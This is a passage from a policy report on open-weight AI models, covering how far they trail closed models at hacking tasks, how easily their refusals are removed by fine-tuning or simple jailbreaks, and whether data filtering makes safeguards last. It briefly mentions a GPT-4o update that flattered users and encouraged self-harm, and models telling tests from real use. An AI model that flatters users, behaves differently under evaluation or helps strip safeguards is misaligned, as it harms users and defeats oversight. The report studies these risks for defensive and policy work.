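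| Distill a closed model | Only to improve a downloaded model | Only to improve a downloaded model | Realistic, on a large scale |
| Misuse a closed model | Realistic, but unreliable | Realistic, with staff to replace lost accounts | Realistic, but exposes its plans |
| Download an open-weight model | Realistic, on rented computing | Realistic, on rented computing | Realistic, on its own computing |

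The second premise is strongest when the malicious actor is a state. If every developer stopped publishing weights, China could still train its own models and try to steal or distill the best American ones. Export controls might weaken or delay China's models, but no rule on publishing weights would leave its government without capable AI. A poorer state with skilled hackers but few chips might steal a model, but it would otherwise depend on what developers in other countries publish or sell.

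For individuals, the premise depends mostly on open release. Without downloadable models, a lone criminal would have to use a closed model that its developer monitors, and could lose access at any time. Criminal groups would be only slightly better off. They have more money and people, but Scattered Spider's entire income wouldn't have covered a year of Z.ai's research computing.

China's ability to train its own models doesn't show that a fraudster could get a model that nobody has published. Individuals can already get models that are online, so the premise that bad actors will have AI despite regulation is true for those models. It may stay false for abilities that only closed models have until someone publishes a model that matches them. In mid-2026, AISI put the delay before open models catch up at four to seven months for hacking, and Epoch AI's *Data Insights* put it at six to seven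 months in October.

### Having a model and using it well

Someone who gets a model may still be unable to do much harm with it. Zhang proposes describing potential attackers by six attributes: technical sophistication, knowledge of the relevant field, organisation, infrastructure, money and time. A downloaded model can supply some of the knowledge and technical skill, but not a laboratory, trustworthy accomplices or a way to launder a ransom.

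AISI tested how far models could get alone in a 32-step attack on a simulated network. The researchers estimate that the attack would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 as far as step 11, then stalled. The network had no active defenders, so a real company would probably be harder to break into. But AISI didn't try to get the best possible performance out of the open-weight models. A skilled attacker who gave GLM-5.2 better tools, or took over when it got stuck, might get further than the test suggests, while a beginner using the same model might not know how to continue once it stalled.

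Models make up for some missing expertise. In a March 2026 study that Zhang describes, beginners who answered biosecurity questions with the help of several leading models were about four times as accurate as similar beginners who had only ordinary internet search. But the study tested knowledge, and making a weapon also takes materials, equipment and practical skill.

Hugging Face's response to the July intrusion shows what a skilled team can do with a downloaded model. Its staff ran GLM-5.2 on the company's own hardware to analyse more than 17,000 recorded actions, and finished in hours what would usually have taken days. They already knew their own systems and what an intrusion looks like. An experienced criminal group could save time similarly, but a beginner would first have to learn which questions to ask.

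## How long does keeping a model closed delay others?

A criminal who can't misuse or steal a closed model has to wait until someone publishes an equally good one. In 2026 that wait was about two to seven months, depending on the task and on how researchers measured it. So the premise that malicious actors can get capable models anyway has usually become true within months.

### How researchers measure the gap

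Researchers measure the open-closed gap by testing an open-weight model on a set of tasks, finding the earliest closed model that did at least as well, and counting the time between the two releases. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) does this with an index of general ability from the testing firm Artificial Analysis. Moonshot AI published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November 2026, and the model's score matched that of Claude Fable 5.1, which Anthropic had released 64 days earlier. People who rely on open-weight models had therefore waited 64 days for that level of ability. By 3 December they were 93 days behind, because nobody had published a stronger open-weight model, and this second number grows by one every day until somebody does.

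The result also depends on which closed models count. Raschka includes only those that the public could use. That leaves out Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic gave to selected partners in April 2026, and any model that a company used only internally. Counting these models could only make the gap longer.

Chinese releases are the main reason the gap isn't wider. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, was 177 days behind on 3 December. Without Chinese releases, people who rely on downloadable models would probably have been about six months behind on this index instead of three.

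Trend lines have predicted the gap poorly. Writing in *Prediction* in June, Dborin (2026) extended the trend on another Artificial Analysis index and calculated that the gap would close on 3 December 2026. Dborin doubted this because the average gap across 18 benchmarks had stayed at just under five months. On 3 December, Claude Fable 5.2 led Raschka's index with 368 points, and Kimi K3.1 Pro had 337.

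### The UK study of July 2026

Hacking ability matters more here than general ability. The most detailed public measurement of it comes from AISI's July study of GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro. Its 70 short tasks covered skills such as finding flaws in software, working out what a compiled program does, attacking websites and breaking encryption. AISI sorted the tasks by the experience a person would need to complete them.

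| Level | Typical experience | Tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Technical non-expert | A technical background, little cybersecurity | 18 |
| Apprentice | 1 to 3 years in cybersecurity | 25 |
| Practitioner | 3 to 10 years | 19 |
| Expert | 10 years or more | 8 |

Each model had five attempts at each task and could use up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt. GLM-5.2 did about as well at all four levels as Claude Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex, which had come out four months earlier. V4-Pro matched Claude Opus 4.5, which was five months older.

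The gap was larger on the 32-step network attack, in which GLM-5.2 stalled around step 11. Each model tried the attack ten times, and GLM-5.2 got about as far on average as Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and hadn't been among the best closed models for hacking.

AISI based its estimate of four to seven months on these results. In unpublished tests of models released between January and September 2025, it had found a gap of six to ten months. The gap has probably narrowed, but the two ranges overlap and the newer one comes from only two models.

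AISI acknowledges several limits. It gives the network results less weight because it has far fewer simulated networks than short tasks. It can't tell whether a model stalls because it lacks hacking skill or because it loses track of a long plan. It also made no special effort to get the best performance from the open-weight models, so the true gap may be slightly smaller. Most importantly, the July results couldn't show how long open-weight models would take to repeat the jumps in hacking ability that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April 2026, which were some of the largest AISI had ever seen. The closed models that GLM-5.2 and V4-Pro matched were all released before then.

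### The American assessments

The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) got a similar result for GLM-5.2 by a different method. Its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) combined many benchmarks using item response theory, a statistical technique that estimates how difficult each task is and how able each model is. GLM-5.2's hacking ability was similar to that of Opus 4.6, released four months earlier, and its overall ability was similar to that of GPT-5.2, released six months earlier.

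CAISI and AISI then jointly tested Kimi K3 before Moonshot published its weights. UK AISI / CAISI (2026) found that the model reached step 17 of the 32-step attack on average, compared with 28.5 for the best American models. It completed the attack in one of ten attempts, while the two most reliable closed models completed it in six and seven.

The difference was larger on ExploitBench, a test in which a model receives a known flaw in the software that runs JavaScript in Google's Chrome browser and tries to turn it into an attack. The most serious result is arbitrary code execution, which lets attackers run their own commands on the victim's computer. The strongest closed models achieved this for an average of 20 of the 41 flaws, while Kimi K3 achieved it for none.

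Z.ai's GLM-5.3, released in August, scored 54.4 per cent on ExploitBench by Z.ai's own measurements, more than double GLM-5.2's 24.4 per cent. These figures are believable because Z.ai's scores for the older models almost exactly match those from the two governments' joint tests, which put GLM-5.2 at 24 per cent and Kimi K3 at 32. Japan's AI safety institute also found that GLM-5.3 was more than twice as good as its predecessor at developing attack code, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超* (2026).

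The model also got better at long attacks. The security firm Irregular's *Assessing GLM-5.2 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* reported that GLM-5.2 often completed the early stages of an attack but never finished any of the firm's multi-stage scenarios. GLM-5.3 finished 3 of 13 at least once, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026). Irregular had never recorded a better result from an open-weight model, though GLM-5.3 still trailed the leading closed models.

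### Anthropic's comparison with Mythos Preview

In April, Anthropic considered Mythos Preview too dangerous for general release. It later compared that model with GLM-5.3, an open-weight model. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that GLM-5.3 built working exploits in 50 of 410 attempts and Mythos Preview in 56, a difference small enough to be chance. The paper also reports that GLM-5.3's safeguards were easy to bypass, and it quotes a 17 September assessment in which CAISI called GLM-5.3 the most cyber-capable open-weight model.

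On this test, Mythos Preview's ability took between four and five months to reach the public, which was faster than Anthropic had expected. In May, *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng and Lucas, 2026) predicted that models of this level would be widely available in another 6 to 12 months, but GLM-5.3's weights were online about three months later.

Anthropic competes with Z.ai, so it has little to gain from telling customers that a much cheaper rival is as good as one of its own models. It does gain, though, if governments come to see downloadable rivals as dangerous. The main finding is still plausible, since CAISI measured 57.2 per cent for Mythos Preview on ExploitBench, close to the 54.4 per cent that Z.ai reports for GLM-5.3. But Mythos Preview was no longer the frontier by August, because Anthropic had released the stronger Mythos 5 in June.

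Epoch AI's estimate of six to seven months seems to put GLM-5.3 further back. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* compares models on an index that combines several hacking benchmarks. The disagreement may come from which date the months are counted from. Mantell and Stewart (2026), writing in *The Epoch Brief* on 23 October, describe the result as today's best open-weight model against the closed models of six to seven months ago. That would be late March or April, about when Mythos Preview appeared. If Barry counted back from GLM-5.3's release in August instead, the two results do differ by about two months.

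### Why the gap differs by task

The gap between the open GLM-5.3 and the closed Mythos 5 varies widely within a single field. On CyberGym, which tests whether a model can find security flaws and confirm that they are real, Z.ai reports 84.5 per cent for GLM-5.3 and 83.8 per cent for Mythos 5, so there was no gap. On ExploitBench, Mythos 5 was far ahead with 78.0 per cent. Baptista and Chen, reporting for Reuters, describe a third test in which models developed as many attacks as they could in a fixed time. GLM-5.3 completed 105 tasks in two hours and 130 in six, while Mythos 5 completed 181 and 247, so the extra time helped the closed model much more.

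The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation may explain why Kimi K3 had strong general results but produced no complete exploits. A company that trains on Claude's answers can copy its general skills, but Anthropic's filters block advanced hacking requests, so the copied data would rarely include answers to them. If this is right, a closed developer's filters protect the public both by stopping some attackers directly and by keeping dangerous skills out of rivals' training data.

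Z.ai seems to have found another way to teach those skills. According to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, Z.ai made GLM-5.3 by fine-tuning GLM-5.2 in a larger and more varied set of simulated workspaces, including some that rewarded the model for finding security flaws. The article says the model's skill at exploiting flaws grew more than Z.ai intended. Z.ai hasn't published details of the training data, so outsiders can't rule out that distillation contributed. But a developer that can check automatically whether an attack worked doesn't need a stronger model's answers to train on.

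The choice of test can also hide a gap. GLM-5.2 scored 98.6 per cent on one of CAISI's mathematics tests, less than a point behind Mythos Preview, because the test is too easy to separate strong models. On PortBench, a programming test that CAISI keeps private, GLM-5.2 scored 41.7 per cent and Mythos Preview 80.1. Z.ai had placed GLM-5.2 between Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 on standard coding benchmarks, but CAISI found it significantly worse than the older Opus 4.6 on PortBench. Developers can prepare for public tests, deliberately or not, so results on those tests may understate the gap.

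### Z.ai's two-week delay

Z.ai itself treated GLM-5.3 as a risk. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* reports that the company held back the weights for two weeks while it tested the model and strengthened its safeguards, and gave selected security partners access in controlled environments. Others could still pay to use the model through Z.ai's coding subscription and API, so only the release of the weights was delayed.

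Z.ai presented the release as a benefit to defenders, arguing in a post on X that an open world "must also have an open shield". It said its models had already found more than 2,400 security flaws, over 1,000 of them serious, in software including the Linux kernel, and it offered to scan the code of open-source projects.

The decision shows that a developer committed to publishing weights can still give defenders a head start. But two weeks is very little time to fix flaws in widely used software, and it is much shorter than the delay from the open-closed gap, which happens without any coordination.

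### Is the gap widening again?

On 8 December, AISI published its first measurement of how long open-weight models took to catch up after the spring jumps. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) compares the two models on three new simulated networks with better security than the old one. One of them, Doing Life, represents a small company that follows basic security guidance and has antivirus software on every machine. Kimi K3.1 Pro completed that attack in three of ten attempts and Mythos 5 in two, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *UK AISI says open-weight Kimi K3.1 Pro matches Claude Mythos 5* (2026). Faisal (2026), in *Open-Weight Kimi K3.1 Pro Matches Claude Mythos 5 in UK Cyber Tests*, puts the cost at about $42 per successful attack.

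The table sets this beside the earlier measurements, counting from the closed model's release to the publication of the weights.

| Open-weight model | Ability tested | Closed model it matched | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 (June 2026) | Short hacking tasks (AISI) | Opus 4.6 | 4 months |
| GLM-5.2 (June 2026) | 32-step network attack (AISI) | Opus 4.5 | Almost 7 months |
| GLM-5.3 (August 2026) | Building exploits (Fasano and colleagues) | Mythos Preview | 4 to 5 months |
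| Kimi K3.1 Pro (November 2026) | Three network attacks (AISI) | Mythos 5 | About 5 months |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro (November 2026) | General ability (Raschka) | Fable 5.1 | 2 months |

AISI concludes that the gap has stayed roughly the same. Open-weight developers matched the spring jumps about as quickly as they had matched smaller advances.

The best closed models have since improved again. Neither Kimi K3.1 Pro nor Mythos 5 could complete AISI's hardest network, Zero Energy. A week earlier, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* had reported that both of those OpenAI models broke into it without help in every run they completed. GPT-6.2 Astra did so at a median cost of $168, while OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol had never succeeded. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, nobody was defending the network, and a set-up mistake gave the models more initial access than intended.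 Even so, no open-weight model has shown this ability. If none can complete Zero Energy by the summer of 2027, the gap will have widened.

The difference in ability can also grow while the gap in months stays the same. *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts* describes how AISI tracks the length of hacking task that models can finish with 80 per cent reliability. In November 2025 AISI estimated that this length doubled every 8 months, and by February 2026 its estimate was 4.7 months. A closed model six months ahead of an open-weight model can finish tasks about 1.7 times as long at the slower rate, and about 2.4 times as long at the faster rate.

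### What a delay buys

Helen Toner, of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, calls the period before an ability spreads an "adaptation buffer". In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025), she argues that the first model with a new ability is expensive to build, but that the cost then falls quickly and many others acquire the ability. She thinks that trying to keep it scarce permanently will fail, but that governments and companies can see it coming and use the interval to prepare. AISI makes the same point about hacking, describing the gap as time for defenders with access to the best closed models to prepare.

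An invented example shows how much the length of the interval matters. Suppose a new closed model can find a set of flaws in widely used software, and defenders with access to it fix 8 per cent of the remaining flaws each month. After *t* months, they have fixed 1 − 0.92^*t* of the original flaws. The table also includes a slower and a faster rate.

| Flaws fixed each month | After 4 months | After 7 months | After 10 months |
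|---|---|---|---|
| 2% of those remaining | 8% | 13% | 18% |
| 8% of those remaining | 28% | 44% | 57% |
| 16% of those remaining | 50% | 70% | 83% |

If defenders fix 8 per cent of the remaining flaws each month, cutting the gap from ten months to four months halves the number they can fix before attackers get a similar model. Z.ai's two weeks would be enough to fix about 4 per cent. But defenders who work twice as fast fix more in four months than defenders at 8 per cent do in seven, so working faster can make up for a shorter gap. At 2 per cent a month, even ten months leave more than four-fifths of the flaws open.

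Real defenders would fix the most dangerous flaws first, so the early months are probably worth more than in the example. But programmers keep writing new code with new flaws, and a fix protects nobody until users have installed it. In *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026) had GLM-5.3 study security fixes that Mozilla had published for Firefox but not yet delivered to users. For about $1,000 of computing, the model worked out the flaws and built an attack that could read files on the computer of anyone who visited a malicious web page. Once attackers have a model this good, they can also use a published fix to find the flaw. Fixes that reach users before attackers have such a model don't carry that risk, which is another reason to finish early.

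### Is restriction futile?

An essay in Lawfare calls keeping dangerous models from bad actors "an unwinnable battle". It urges governments to plan for a world in which everyone has their own model as good as Mythos 5, and to focus on better security instead of export bans and mandatory guardrails. The measurements partly support this argument. As far as AISI's and Anthropic's tests can show, every hacking ability that closed models had by June 2026 was available for download by November, and no rule can now withdraw it.

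Defenders can still use the months before open models catch up. Anthropic's trusted partners, for instance, used Mythos Preview to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities before models like GLM-5.3 arrived. As long as developers hold back each new generation for a while, defenders with early access stay several months ahead of people who depend on downloads. Toner and the Lawfare essay agree that dangerous abilities will spread and that society has to adapt, so they differ mainly over whether delaying the spread is worth the drawbacks.

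A delay is worth less if defenders are already overwhelmed. Nathan Lambert had argued against limits on open models, but he reconsidered the danger they posed in October after a wave of serious vulnerability disclosures. In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) takes reports of strain on security responders as a sign that the system was working, but expects the rise in vulnerabilities to take a long time to level off.

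Delaying access to frontier models may also do little to prevent much of ordinary crime. Saxe, in *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency*, argues that most criminal groups aren't held back by any single difficult task, so a model they can run privately could transform their work by helping with many routine tasks, even if it is months behind the best. A gang that uses GLM-5.2 to manage several break-ins at once doesn't need a new Chrome exploit. Restrictions on newer models can't remove that help, though they can still delay attacks that GLM-5.2 is too weak to carry out.

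## Can a model be published with safeguards that last?

Open-weight models usually catch up with closed ones within months, so it matters whether developers can publish a capable model that criminals can't turn to harmful uses. If developers could do this, the public would get almost everything the model can do, while criminals would still lack its most dangerous abilities. Nobody has yet shown that this works for a frontier model. Refusals are easy to remove, and attempts to make them permanent have mostly failed. Leaving dangerous material out of the training data has worked better, but only in small models and for subjects such as biology and medicine.

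### Why refusals are easy to remove

A language model gets most of its knowledge from pretraining, the long first stage in which it learns to predict enormous amounts of text. The developer then fine-tunes it to answer questions helpfully and refuse harmful ones. Fine-tuning changes how the model responds but leaves nearly all its knowledge intact, so a model that refuses to discuss dangerous viruses still has what it learned about them. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) quotes an earlier paper that describes the result of fine-tuning as a "wrapper" around abilities that remain underneath.

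Someone with a model's weights can train it further to comply with requests it was trained to refuse. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues conclude in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) that enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo any model's safeguards, so a developer can only hope to make removing them burdensome. People have already fine-tuned thousands of open-weight text models specifically to disable their safeguards.

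Vonk (2026), in *Open weights, no brakes*, puts the cost of removing GLM-5.3's safeguards at about $1,200. That is one blogger's figure, but even if the true cost is ten times higher, it is far less than the $8 million or more needed to train a base model of this size. Harris's condition for new open releases is that these two costs be about equal, and GLM-5.3 falls far short of it.

This is a serious problem because developers now rely on safeguards to justify releasing some models. According to Bengio and colleagues, several companies added safeguards to models they released in 2025 because tests couldn't rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. An open developer with the same test results can add safeguards too, but can't keep them in place. In Zhang's summary, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* sorts protections into four layers: training, controls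 on how people use the model, monitoring after release, and society's ability to withstand harm. No single safeguard has proved sufficient. Developers who publish a model's weights lose control of the second and third layers, so they have to rely much more on training.

### How well GLM-5.3's safeguards worked

Even after Z.ai's two-week delay to strengthen GLM-5.3's safeguards, Fasano and colleagues at Anthropic used simple techniques to get past them between 64 and 100 per cent of the time in simulated tests. The same attacks never succeeded against Claude models with their safeguards on.

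Anthropic was comparing a competitor's product with its own, so outside evidence is useful. The safety organisation SaferAI tested the previous model, GLM-5.2, and found that it refused none of the offensive hacking or sensitive biology tasks, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*. Claude Opus 4.7 refused so consistently that SaferAI couldn't finish the hacking test on it. CAISI was less critical of GLM-5.2, calling its performance on safeguards and security "mixed".

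These results partly reflect how much effort Z.ai put into refusals, and another developer could do better. OpenAI did with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model released in August 2025. The published version scored zero on a set of questions about creating biological threats because it always refused to answer. But in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, OpenAI researchers (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) trained a copy to comply, which cut its refusal rate on unsafe requests to nearly zero without making it less capable in general. Strong refusals can still stop someone who downloads the official version and gives up when it refuses, but they do little against anyone prepared to look for a modified copy.

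### Training a model to resist tampering

Some researchers try to make the safeguards harder to remove. The developer takes a finished model and two collections of text, one about the dangerous subject and one covering what the model should keep. Training then scrambles the model's internal processing of the first collection while leaving its processing of the second unchanged. One version is called circuit breaking. A more elaborate version adds a simulated attacker, which searches for small changes inside the model that would bring the unwanted behaviour back, so that the developer can train against them. If this worked, little of that behaviour would remain for later fine-tuning to restore.

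In practice, the knowledge usually comes back quickly. O'Brien and colleagues report that attackers could consistently undo earlier methods within several hundred steps of fine-tuning or fewer, where each step is one small adjustment of the weights. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, found the same with a leading "unlearning" method, which tries to erase a subject from a finished model. At first the model looked far worse at medicine than models trained on little medical text, but its medical ability returned almost immediately once fine-tuning began.

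People can even remove this protection by accident. When O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned models on ordinary Wikipedia text, circuit breaking quickly stopped working. A company that fine-tuned such a model on its own documents might disable the safeguard without knowing it.

It is also hard to tell which defences are best because, according to *TamperBench* (2026), researchers use different attacks, different assumptions about the attacker and different measures of success. Without a shared standard, a defence can look strong just because its inventors tested it against weak attacks. *TamperBench* provides a common set of nine attacks, tried on 21 open-weight models.

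### Leaving dangerous material out of the training data

The other main approach is to keep the model from learning the dangerous material. O'Brien and colleagues, from the research group EleutherAI, the UK AI Security Institute and Oxford, tested this on weapons-related biology. They used harmless questions on neighbouring subjects as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge.

A simple program first searched every training document for technical terms such as "pathogen". More than 90 per cent of the documents contained too few of these terms to need a closer look. The team then ran the rest through a small language model and removed those it classified as being about the unwanted subjects. In the strictest version, the team skipped this second check and removed everything the program had flagged, which was 8 to 9 per cent of the documents. The team then trained models with 6.9 billion parameters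 from scratch, some on the filtered text and some on the original. Running the small language model took less than 1 per cent of the computing used for training.

The filtered models did as well as the others on general tests but much worse on the weapons-related biology, where they did no better than chance on one type of question. They also resisted when the team attacked them with 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on about 300 million tokens of text about the missing subjects, more than ten times as much as models with the other safeguards could withstand.

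The computing for this attack took about 17 hours on two Nvidia chips, which would cost roughly $100 at $3 per chip per hour. Finding the right text is harder. The creators of the dataset used in the attack spent more than $200,000 on it and related material, and O'Brien and colleagues think an attacker might need tens of thousands of dollars and considerable expert help to assemble something similar. That could stop a lone amateur, but not a state. But if one skilled group restored the knowledge and published its copy of the model, the amateur could download it.

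The known weakness of filtering is that a model can still use the missing information if someone supplies it. When the team gave the models a scientific abstract containing the answer, the filtered ones used it about as well as the others. Circuit breaking helped, but no combination of defences withstood an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and supplied the text. O'Brien and colleagues reply that someone who can find the right papers could read them without a model, so the model adds little. This is convincing for a single fact, but less so for a model that can combine dozens of papers and explain why an experiment failed.

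Two teams extended this work in 2026, using medicine as the subject to remove. Rathi and Radford filtered individual tokens instead of whole documents, so a useful article could stay in the training data without its medical passages. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi removed whole documents, but after every 50 ordinary training steps they also took one step in the opposite direction on some of the removed documents, which made the model worse at predicting medical text.

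| Experiment | Largest model | Subject removed | How well it resisted fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| O'Brien and colleagues | 6.9 billion parameters | Weapons-related biology | Still resisted after about 300 million tokens |
| Rathi and Radford | 1.8 billion | Medicine | Took 13 times as many tokens to undo as unlearning |
| Glarou and Jaggi | 1 billion | Medicine | Took 2.09 million tokens to undo, compared with 0.10 million for filtering alone |

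Both 2026 methods became more effective as the models grew, which is encouraging because real models are far larger. After token filtering, Rathi and Radford's largest model predicted medical text only as well as an ordinary model trained with one seven-thousandth of the computation. When they removed whole documents instead, the figure was about one-thirtieth. They also found that token filtering made it easier to teach the model to refuse medical questions afterwards.

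But Glarou and Jaggi point out that their numbers are small in absolute terms. Filtering alone failed after the model had read about one novel's worth of medical text, and their own method failed after about twenty novels' worth. This seems to contradict O'Brien and colleagues' figure of 300 million tokens, but the experiments measured different things. Glarou and Jaggi stopped counting when the model could predict medical articles as well as an unfiltered model could, while O'Brien and colleagues asked their model questions about a much more specialised subject. Learning to imitate medical writing may be much easier than learning the facts.

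These models are all far from the frontier, and the largest has less than 1 per cent as many parameters as GLM-5.2. Casper and colleagues say it is unclear whether bigger models, which learn more from each example, need much more thorough filtering, or whether they could work out dangerous facts from harmless text that the filters let through.

### How OpenAI tested gpt-oss before release

A developer that can't make safeguards last can instead test whether the model would be dangerous without them. OpenAI did this before it published gpt-oss-120b. Wallace and colleagues acted as an attacker who had excellent technical skills and a computing budget in the millions of dollars, but could not train such a model from scratch.

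After removing the refusals, they trained one version on biology problems, with a web browser, and another on hacking exercises. They compared both with o3, a closed model that OpenAI had already judged to be below its "High" risk level. In biology, a model reaches that level if it gives novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. They also compared the biology version with open-weight models from DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Alibaba, to estimate how much risk the release would add.

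The biology version beat o3 by one point on one of OpenAI's four tests and did worse on the other three. On tests from the outside organisation SecureBio, the two were about equal. The biology version was generally a little better than the other open-weight models. The hacking version scored below o3 on exercises from professional competitions, and neither model could break into any of the simulated networks without hints. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the company's Safety Advisory Group concluded that even the retrained model had not reached High in either field.

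This is a much better test than counting refusals, because it examines the model that a capable attacker would actually use. But it can't establish the worst that anyone could do. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that their training data was limited and that attackers might build better tools around the model. The published weights also stay available, so attackers have years to improve their methods. Zhang quotes the machine-learning professor David Krueger, who told Canadian legislators in February 2026 that current tests can show that a model is dangerous but "cannot show that it is safe". Bengio and colleagues add that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use, so a test may miss a dangerous ability.

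OpenAI didn't retrain the other open-weight models it compared with gpt-oss, so it probably underestimated what attackers could do with them, and gpt-oss may have added even less risk than the results suggest. With this kind of comparison, though, a developer can always argue that its model is only slightly more dangerous than the last one published. Wallace and colleagues warn that a series of such releases could reach a high level of risk even if each one added only a little, and say that developers should consider absolute risk too.

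The result also depended on gpt-oss being fairly weak. A year later, GLM-5.3 could build Chrome exploits about as often as Mythos Preview. A developer that ran the same test on a model like that would have a much harder time justifying publication.

OpenAI had also tried filtering, with little success. It removed some hazardous material and roughly halved the amount of text from several biology-related sources, yet gpt-oss did about as well at biology as o4-mini, a closed model trained without that reduction. The remaining text still left plenty to learn from, which may explain why the effect was much smaller than the one O'Brien and colleagues got. Casper and colleagues think the details of the filtering matter a great deal, but developers rarely publish enough of them for anyone to compare.

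### Why filtering suits biology better than hacking

O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works best on precise knowledge found in a small share of the training documents. Much of the biology relevant to weapons is like this. A developer can remove specialised papers on making viruses more infectious and still have a model that writes good software and explains photosynthesis. Filtering has done much less to prevent toxic language or willingness to help with harmful requests, because a model doesn't need rare facts for either.

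Hacking depends on skills that any good programmer has. To find a security flaw, a model has to read code and work out what happens when the program gets unexpected input, which is also how programmers find ordinary bugs. A developer could remove hacking tutorials from the training data, but a model that still understood programming might work out much of what they teach. Removing enough code to prevent that would ruin the model for the work many customers want from it. Casper and colleagues list hacking among the abilities for which it is still unclear how much filtering helps.

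OpenAI's test supports this view. Extra training on hacking exercises barely improved gpt-oss, and most of its failures had little to do with security. It managed its time badly, misused its tools and abandoned promising ideas too early. Web browsing turned up useful information only 4 per cent of the time. If a lack of facts wasn't holding the model back, removing facts wouldn't have made it much safer, and any general improvement in handling long tasks would probably have made it better at hacking.

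Missing hacking skills would also be easier to restore than missing knowledge of biological weapons, because a model can practise on attacks that a computer checks automatically, much as GLM-5.3 did. Restoring the biological knowledge would require rare documents, expert advice or a laboratory to check the answers.

Filtering biology out of training data harms legitimate users, including vaccine researchers who study the same viruses. Casper and colleagues find that filtering seems to last when developers remove whole fields, but not when they remove narrow topics, so a durable filter may have to remove a good deal of legitimate science. O'Brien and colleagues suggest a partial remedy for closed models, in which the company could keep the sensitive knowledge in a separate database and let the model consult it only when working for trusted users. This would take advantage of filtering's main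 weakness, which is that a filtered model can still use information it is given.

### Closed models' safeguards fail too

Supporters of open weights can fairly object that closed models aren't secure either. Rathi and Radford, one of whom works at Anthropic, write that even the filters on closed models fail against jailbreaks that take little effort to find. Amazon's researchers, for instance, needed only days to get past some of Fable 5's safeguards in June 2026. So although simple attacks failed against Claude in Anthropic's comparison with GLM-5.3, a skilled attacker might still succeed.

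The remaining advantage of a closed model is that its developer can repair it, as Anthropic did by adding a classifier to Fable 5. Casper and colleagues give an earlier example from April 2025, when outside testers found that an update to OpenAI's GPT-4o flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, so OpenAI went back to the previous version. It couldn't do that with its open model, gpt-oss-120b, because people keep the copies they download, and they were downloading more than 3 million a month.

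A company can fix only the safeguard failures it learns about, and a fix doesn't take back working exploit code that an attacker has already obtained. A fix can also make the model worse for honest users, as Fable 5's classifier did. An attacker also has little reason to try to get around a closed model's safeguards once an open-weight model can do the same job.

When only closed models have an ability so far, though, repairs to their safeguards make an attacker's access to it much less dependable. By contrast, a way past GLM-5.3's safeguards keeps working for as long as the attacker keeps a copy of the model.

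## How much harm have published models added?

Criminals can strip the safeguards from a published model, but publication adds harm only if they then do something they couldn't have done anyway. The clearest evidence of added harm concerns sexual images of people who didn't consent to them. Hackers use open-weight models too, but most documented cases involve closed ones, and nobody has counted the attacks that depended on published weights. The evidence on biological weapons comes only from tests.

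### A method for measuring added harm

The method of judging a release by its marginal risk comes from Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, who proposed it in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024). They adapted it from threat modelling, in which security engineers work out who might attack a system and how. It has six steps:

1. Identify the threat, including who would misuse the model, how, and with what resources.
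2. Estimate the existing risk, meaning the harm of this kind that people can do without open models.
3. Describe the existing defences, such as spam filters or criminal laws.
4. Look for evidence that open models add to the risk, given those defences.
5. Ask how easily society could defend itself against whatever they add.
6. State the assumptions and the uncertainty.

How much harm a published model adds depends on the baseline. Compared with what is already online, a model that only repeats information from Wikipedia about a virus adds no risk. A comparison with offering the same model through a closed interface has to account for the failures of closed models' safeguards.

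Kapoor and colleagues checked seven earlier studies of misuse against the six steps and found six of them incomplete. They concluded that each of those six did too little to show that open models had made society less safe, not that it was wrong. An incomplete study doesn't show that the models are harmless either, so much of the dispute is about who has to prove their case. Several of the 25 authors worked for organisations that publish or promote open models, including Meta, Hugging Face and EleutherAI. The method doesn't favour either side, but it leaves out the benefits of a release and dangers nobody has thought of yet.

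### Sexual images

Kapoor and colleagues found a considerable marginal risk when they applied the method to sexual images altered without the subject's consent. The risk was already serious because people had long made such pictures with Photoshop, and a Telegram bot had used older AI techniques to produce more than 100,000 sexualised images of women.

Open image models made this easier because a user could fine-tune one to produce pictures of a particular person, then share it with people who had no technical skill. The developer of a closed image generator can block such requests, but users of an open one can easily get around its safeguards. Many open models also run on an iPhone or a laptop, so there is no hosting company to close the user's account.

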